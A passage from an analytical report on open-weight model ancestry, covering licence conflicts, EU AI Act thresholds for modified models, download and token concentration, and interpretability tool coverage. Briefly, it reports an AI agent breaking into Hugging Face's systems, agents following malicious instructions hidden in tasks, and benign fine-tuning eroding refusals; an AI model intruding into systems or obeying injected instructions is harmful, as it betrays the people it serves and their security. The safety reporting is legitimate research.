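Duan and colleagues acknowledge that some people think developers needn't comply with a model's licence, either because copyright in models is uncertain or because the developers never signed anything. Some people also argue that distillation creates no derivative work, since a model's outputs aren't part of the model. Meta tried to restrict the use of outputs by contract. Its Llama 3 licence prohibited using them to improve any other large language model, but Meta later relaxed this term.

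*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traced the software, models and datasets behind applications that use language models, and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of these supply chains. Many of the conflicts involved missing licences. Conflicts between models and their bases usually came from combining a permissive licence with a developer's own AI licence, and the conflicting terms included those on attribution.

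*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. The program wouldn't help with a base that nobody has recorded, because it works only when the models in an application are known.

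Standard licences could prevent some of these conflicts. Duan and colleagues propose a set called ModelGo, from which developers choose terms such as attribution or non-commercial use. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes another attempt, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1. Neither changes the terms of models already released.

### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do.

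The European Commission considers a company or person that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

An example shows how high this threshold is. A company fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on 50,000 customer conversations with an average length of 2,000 tokens and goes through them three times. That makes 300 million training tokens. A common estimate of training compute is

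compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, and Digital Applied (2026) puts its training data at 15.5 trillion tokens.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | 5.2 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| The fine-tune | 300 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tune would have to be about 17,000 times larger to reach the threshold. If Moonshot used more data than this estimate assumes, the threshold would be higher. The number of parameters hardly matters, because it appears in both calculations and cancels out. The Commission intended this, to treat small and large models equally.

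If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. In the example, the fallback threshold for an ordinary model would be about 30 times lower than the real one, but the fine-tune would still use far less compute than the fallback.

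Composer 2 is one of the few modifications that probably exceed the threshold. If a quarter of its compute came from Kimi, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot did, or nine times the threshold. Using the same estimate for Kimi, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The quarter share and the Kimi estimate are both too rough to show whether Composer 2 exceeds 10²⁵.

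A modifier who becomes a provider has these duties:

- It documents the modification for the authorities and for companies that build the model into their products.
- It has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of training content, both limited to the data used in the modification.
- If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a representative there.
- If the original model has systemic risk, it notifies the Commission and assesses and reduces the risks of the modified model.

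A company can hardly document its changes to a model without naming the model, so these duties should leave a record of the base. But the technical documentation goes to authorities and business partners, not to the public.

Models without systemic risk are exempt from the requirements for technical documentation and a representative if they are free under an open-source licence and their weights and basic information about their design and use are public. The Commission accepts licences that require attribution, but not ones that require an extra licence above a certain number of users. The Llama licences require an extra licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Kimi's display condition is harder to classify, because it requires only attribution but depends on the size of the product.

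The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. Almost all the adapters, fine-tunes and quantized copies on Hugging Face therefore create no new duty to document a parent. The threshold could also miss gradual changes. If five companies in turn each added further training equal to 30% of the original model's compute, the additions would total 150% of that compute, though no single company would have exceeded the threshold.

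The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide enforcement. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

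According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can request documents, obtain access to a model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, make a provider withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Commission says in its answers to common questions that its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies.

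The AI Office may also lack the staff for frequent investigations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A company that does not name its base model is therefore unlikely to hear from the office soon, unless its model is large or has attracted attention for other reasons.

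### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies can already list a product's components in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable file that gives each component's name, version, supplier and licence. If someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search these files to see which of its products contain it.

The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. In CycloneDX, a model can be a component with a "pedigree" field that lists its ancestors. In SPDX, a labelled relationship between two entries can mark one component as the descendant of another. In either format, an entry for Composer 2 could list Kimi K2.5 as its ancestor, along with Kimi's supplier, Moonshot, and its modified MIT licence.

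Unlike Hugging Face's `base_model` tag, such a file can describe a product that has no page on Hugging Face, or a base that its developer never published there. A company can also give the file only to its customers, which would partly address the worry about competitors. But the supplier writes the entry, so a bill of materials can be incomplete or wrong in the same ways as a tag. A cryptographic hash of the base's weights would identify the exact version, but it wouldn't prove that the company had started from that version.

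There is little evidence that businesses list the models in their products, let alone the models' ancestors. SoftwareSeni, a software company, writes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires bills of materials for software, is speeding up their adoption among businesses, but that doesn't show how many of these bills include models. Compliance with simpler duties is poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 6.38% of the applications it examined preserved any notice from the models they used, although keeping one usually means copying a short text file.

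## How much deployed AI traces back to a few well-studied bases

There is no public count of the AI models in use, and companies rarely publish a list of the ones they run. The closest substitutes are Hugging Face's download counts and OpenRouter's token counts. On Hugging Face, people and programs mostly download small, old models, many of which don't generate text, while recent Chinese models account for most of OpenRouter's tokens.

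### Downloads go mostly to small, old models

By August 2026, about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of those on Hugging Face, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. The other 2.9 million shared the remaining 0.8%, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Most of the Qwen derivatives in Hugging Face's totals have therefore probably had very few users.

Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters had 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion had 1%. These shares are a poor measure of chatbot use, because a small model that isn't a chatbot can have a very large download count. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7.3 million a day, for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model for searching text. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for the whole Qwen family from November 2023 to March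 2026. Much of the embedding model's total presumably comes from servers and automated tests that download the files again each time they start.

None of the 25 most-downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen are dated 2022. Some of those thirteen may be older, because Hugging Face has no creation dates before 2022. Only one model is in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record according to 凤凰网, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 5,156.

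In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that text-generation models accounted for 17.6% of downloads in a sample from Hugging Face, less than models for embedding, comparing and ranking text. The ten most-downloaded models accounted for 24.8% of the sample's downloads, and the top 500 accounted for 79.1%. Only one of the top ten was labelled as a text generator.

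### Has the market become more concentrated?

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads. The index is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38. If the first and third are from the same country, the index for countries is 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with thousands of tiny competitors scores close to 0.

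By this measure, the market was most concentrated in the early years. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the 100 largest developers had more than 90%. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion then brought in many hobbyists and online communities. Developers outside the top 20 raised their share from about 20% to more than half.

This spread counts against the idea that everything descends from a few bases, because Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of derivatives to the developers of their base models in this part of the analysis. The spread would have been less surprising if they had credited only the uploaders. Models whose parents were not recorded would still make the market look more dispersed than it is.

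The ranking of individual developers counts downloads under the account that published each model, not under the base it derives from. For models released in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, which mainly publishes copies of other developers' models for use on local machines, led with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%.

Lambert and Brand's figures give Qwen a far larger share, about 46% of the 2.04 billion downloads they had tracked by March 2026. In February alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined. The shares differ because Lambert and Brand track only prominent language models, use more recent data, and include repeated downloads by one user, whereas Longpre and colleagues also include image generators and count a repackaged Qwen model under the repackager.

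Changes in counting rules make trends hard to follow. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025. The August 2026 figures imply only about 426,000, although the site had grown by more than a million models. Longpre and colleagues removed repeated downloads, which should have lowered their count, so the two analyses must define something else differently. The difference is therefore not evidence that half of the popular models disappeared.

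### Tokens served through OpenRouter

OpenRouter counts the tokens each model on its service processes. In January 2026, DeepSeek accounted for 31.1% of the tokens among the ten most-used open-weight models, and Xiaomi for 27.2%. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had released the month before and which had few downloads on Hugging Face. At the time, Qwen had far more new derivatives than either DeepSeek or Xiaomi.

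Meta's share of these tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while developers went on fine-tuning Llama. The share counts only models in the monthly top ten, so people may still have used Llama in smaller amounts.

DeepSeek's lead has grown since. In the week to 15 November 2026, four DeepSeek models processed 80.15 trillion tokens, or 38% of all tokens on the platform, including those of closed models, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone accounted for 28% of the platform's tokens, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash for 2%.

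The percentages depend on the total number of tokens, for which sources give three different figures. DoNews reports 211 trillion. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives 194 trillion for the same week. OpenRouter's annual report, *State of AI, 2026* (2026), gives 182 trillion. With the lowest total, DeepSeek's share would be 44%.

Open-weight models processed 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Customers still spent nearly three quarters of their money on closed models, which usually cost more per token. 刘 reports that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on writing code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 5.2%.

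Counting tokens also gives AI agents a lot of weight, because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026, the average request from accounts that OpenRouter classifies as agentic had 86,200 tokens, about 25 times as many as the roughly 3,500 for accounts that behave like people. In November, agentic accounts made 21% of requests but used 79% of tokens. A model that is popular for long coding jobs can therefore lead the token ranking even if far more people use another model.

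Prices and promotions also affect the ranking. DoNews notes that MiniMax M3.1 Flash's token usage fell by a third in one week after a free period ended. The next week it rose by more than 400%, according to 刘. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in the top ten while it was free. Customers may drop such models as soon as they have to pay.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* from early December includes no Qwen model in a list of the most-used models over thirty days. The list can miss Qwen use because many Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop or a single server, so their users have less need for OpenRouter. Downloads also split by size. Lambert and Brand find that Qwen has 44% of downloads for models below 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% for those above 250 billion. They argue that all the available measures show similar trends, which is true of the shift from American to Chinese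 models but not of the relative popularity of Qwen and DeepSeek.

Some of the traffic goes to models of unknown origin. OpenRouter sometimes offers models that their developers want to test anonymously. In early December, one such model, Tinsel Alpha, processed 686 billion tokens in a week. Its developer was listed only as "stealth", so customers couldn't know whether it descended from another company's model.

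### Company surveys and private use

刘 points out that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's own. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it, because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users and attracts customers looking for models they can't easily get elsewhere.

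Hugging Face's own staff have used an open-weight model privately. After an AI agent broke into the company's systems, they tried to analyse the attacker's code with closed models, which refused for safety reasons. They then ran a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. OpenRouter would not have recorded this use, and Hugging Face's download counter would have recorded a few file requests at most.

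Surveys of companies can capture some of this use. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that open-weight models had 11% of the enterprise market for language models, down from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter's figure for December 2025 was almost three times as high. Menlo isn't a neutral source, because it invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. But large companies buy AI differently from the developers who use OpenRouter, and the gap between the two figures is large enough that OpenRouter's 78% shouldn't be applied to the whole market.

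Open-weight models' overall share of tokens depends more on the traffic OpenRouter doesn't record than on how precisely it measures its own. Suppose OpenRouter handles 5% of all tokens, and open-weight models account for 78% of tokens there and 15% elsewhere. Their overall share is then 0.05 × 78 + 0.95 × 15, or about 18%. A ten-point error in the OpenRouter figure would change this result by half a point, while the same error in the figure for other traffic would change it by 9.5 points.

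Closed products can't automatically be counted as having no open ancestor. Composer 2, for example, was a closed product based on Kimi K2.5, and outsiders learned this only because an identifier leaked.

### Which models appear in research

A base could count as "well studied" if researchers use it in their papers, if someone has published safety tests of it, or if there are public tools for examining its internal workings. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

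*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million scientific articles for nearly every known language model name. Classifiers then removed false matches, such as "solar" in papers about energy, and passing mentions of models that the researchers hadn't used. Another classifier removed statements about using ChatGPT to edit the manuscript. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In tests, the classifier that judged whether researchers had actually used a model was right 89% of the time.

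Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from papers that use several. Researchers who use one family usually need a model for a particular job, while many who use several are comparing models. The table shows the results for the first half of 2026 next to token usage on OpenRouter for the thirty days to early December.

| Family | Papers using only this family | Papers using several families, including this one | Tokens in OpenRouter's top ten |
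|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | none |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | none |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 388 trillion |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% | none |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% | none |
| GPT-OSS | 0.7% | 6.4% | none |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% | 19 trillion |

Qwen accounts for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers. Researchers and people who make derivatives therefore both favour Qwen, perhaps for the same reasons. It comes in many sizes, and the small ones run on cheap hardware. OpenRouter's customers have different needs. The GLM models from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tencent's Hy4 flash together accounted for 124 trillion tokens there, but neither family has its own row in Dunivin's results.

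Location also affects which models researchers use. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China. Research on Qwen may therefore be concentrated in China, whose papers many Western companies don't follow closely. OpenAI's GPT models, nearly all of them closed, were still the most common overall, used in 44.2% of single-family papers.

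A paper can use a model without studying it. A sociologist who has Qwen sort 50,000 newspaper articles learns about newspapers, and perhaps that Qwen misreads sarcasm. Papers that compare several families are more likely to report findings about the models themselves. DeepSeek is better represented among those papers, which suggests that researchers test it more often than they rely on it. Dunivin also groups models by family, so a paper on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model counts the same as one on a model 200 times larger.

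Even when a model is widely used, much about it remains unknown if nobody knows what it was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, researchers can test a model but can't check whether a test question was in its training data.

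Safety tests are harder to count because companies, governments and academics publish them separately and use different methods. Their results also apply only to the versions tested. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. By November 2026, OpenRouter's customers mostly used DeepSeek's V4.1 models. The earlier result is a good reason to test the V4.1 models for the same weakness, but it doesn't show whether they have it.

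### Which models have interpretability tools

To study what happens inside a network, interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity in one layer of the first into thousands of "features", some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as a programming language or a polite refusal. A transcoder is a related tool that uses such features to imitate what a layer does. Both must be trained on a particular model, so a tool for Gemma 3 4B is no use for Qwen or even for Gemma 3 12B.

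Training these tools for every layer takes a lot of computation, so researchers often rely on published sets. Google DeepMind released one such set, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 autoencoders, one for each combination of layer (32), position in the layer (four) and size (two). The open-source program circuit-tracer works with published transcoders for several Qwen3 models, and the company Goodfire has released autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1.

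| Tool | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Transcoders for circuit-tracer | Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters |
| Goodfire's autoencoders | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), one layer |

Lambert and Brand's report lists the ten most-downloaded language models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026, so this coverage can be compared with downloads. The 70 models had about 2.35 billion downloads in total.

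Nine of them have a tool in the table above: five Qwen3 models (274 million downloads), the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (152 million), two Gemma 3 models (54 million) and DeepSeek-R1 (25 million). Together they had 505 million downloads, or 21% of the total. This is a minimum, because other researchers have published tools for other models. The figure includes DeepSeek-R1, although its tool covers only one layer.

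The same four sets of tools cover none of the models in OpenRouter's thirty-day top ten by tokens served. The DeepSeek models on that list are newer than R1. One reason for the gap in coverage is that an academic group can run an 8-billion-parameter model on one good graphics card and repeat an experiment hundreds of times, while a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs a server with several of the most expensive chips.

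### Calculating a range

When the origin of some models is unknown, the share that descends from studied bases can still be limited to a range. Suppose 50% of use is known to descend from studied bases, 20% is known not to, and 30% is unknown. If none of the unknown part descends from studied bases, the share is 50%. If all of it does, the share is 80%. In general, with Y for the known descendants and N for the known others, the share lies between

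Y and 1 − N

The range is as wide as the unknown part. Better records narrow it, but a larger sample of equally poor records does not.

Download counts don't yet give a useful estimate of how much deployed AI descends from well-studied bases. Longpre and colleagues' annotators looked up the parents of 2,875 models, which had 49.6% of downloads. Even if all of them descended from a studied base, the share for all downloads could be anywhere from 49.6% to 100%. Narrowing that range would require trusting the uploaders' tags for the remaining models.

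OpenRouter's figures for the week to 15 November are more useful, because a few models accounted for most of the tokens. A model counts as "studied" here if it belongs to one of the seven families in the table of research papers. DeepSeek's four models and Kimi K3.1 Pro meet that definition, and they accounted for 83.6 trillion of the 211 trillion tokens, or 39.6%. DoNews also gives figures for nine models from outside these families, including Hy4, GLM 5.3 Flash and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which together accounted for 61.8 trillion tokens, or 29.3%. The remaining 31.1% came from models without separate figures, any of which could be studied or not, so the studied models' share is between 40% and 71%.

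This result assumes that a model's brand name identifies its origin. A company can put its own name on a model built on another, as Rakuten probably did. There is no evidence that the developers of these nine models did so, but the names alone can't rule it out. If only OpenAI's two closed models count as certainly unrelated, the upper limit rises to 95%.

The answer changes much more if "studied" refers to the exact model. The papers in Dunivin's collection end in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so none of those papers can have used either model. Under this stricter definition, both move from the known descendants to the known others.

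| Definition of "studied" | Known to qualify | Known not to qualify | Unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's family appears in the research table | 39.6% | 29.3% | 31.1% | 40–71% |
| The same, but a brand name is no proof of origin | 39.6% | 5.5% | 54.9% | 40–95% |
| Researchers used the exact model by June 2026 | 0% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 0–41% |

The last row has zero known cases because the available figures don't show which versions appear in the papers. Some of DeepSeek's older models probably appear there. All the unknown cases together could raise the share to at most 41%, barely above the minimum under the first definition.

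These ranges cover one week on one platform, so they don't apply to AI use in general. The first two also depend on DeepSeek's current models having something in common with the ones researchers tested. Models sold under the same brand may not share weights, because a developer may train each generation from scratch.

### How far a study of one base reaches

Concentrated use helps researchers with limited budgets. In mid-November, the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter accounted for 79% of all tokens. An institute that tested those 20 would have covered most of the platform's use without tracing which models they derived from, and testing a single DeepSeek model would have covered more than a quarter of it.

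For models that people run themselves, shared ancestry makes each study useful for more models. If a researcher finds a flaw in a Qwen base, they can look for it in the derivatives listed in the model tree. Most of these have weights close to the base's, and Tamura and colleagues found that a model's relatives help predict its performance. He, Shu and colleagues reported that their Llama Scope autoencoders, trained on the base model, transferred fairly well to the chat version. A tool built for one base may therefore work on thousands of fine-tunes that nobody would study individually.

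Researchers can also choose a base because it resembles many others. If a method works on Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which different companies trained on different data, it has a fair chance of working on DeepSeek. For this purpose, whether other models descend from the base matters less than whether large language models generally have the same problems.

However, the models in use change faster than research can follow. OpenRouter added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026. The most-used model in November had been available for about a month, less time than most journals take to review a paper. Twenty safety tests in mid-November would have covered 79% of that week's tokens, but a smaller share each week after that.

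Another weakness is that small models mostly lack the abilities needed for some behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as carrying out a long cyberattack or noticing when they are being tested. Researchers may therefore learn little about those behaviours from studying Gemma 3 1B in detail, however many people download it.

Small changes to the weights can also have large effects on behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A model tree would correctly show the fine-tuned model as a child of Llama 2 7B Chat, but someone who relied on the parent's safety tests would be badly misled.

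How useful a base model's test results are for a derivative depends on what the tests measured and how the model was later changed. A derivative usually keeps its base's tokenizer, the general outline of its knowledge and many of its weaknesses in particular languages, but it can lose refusals more easily. A hospital that runs a quantized copy of a well-tested model can reasonably start with the original's results and check a sample of them. If it runs a fine-tune, it should repeat the safety tests, even if it knows which base the developer used.
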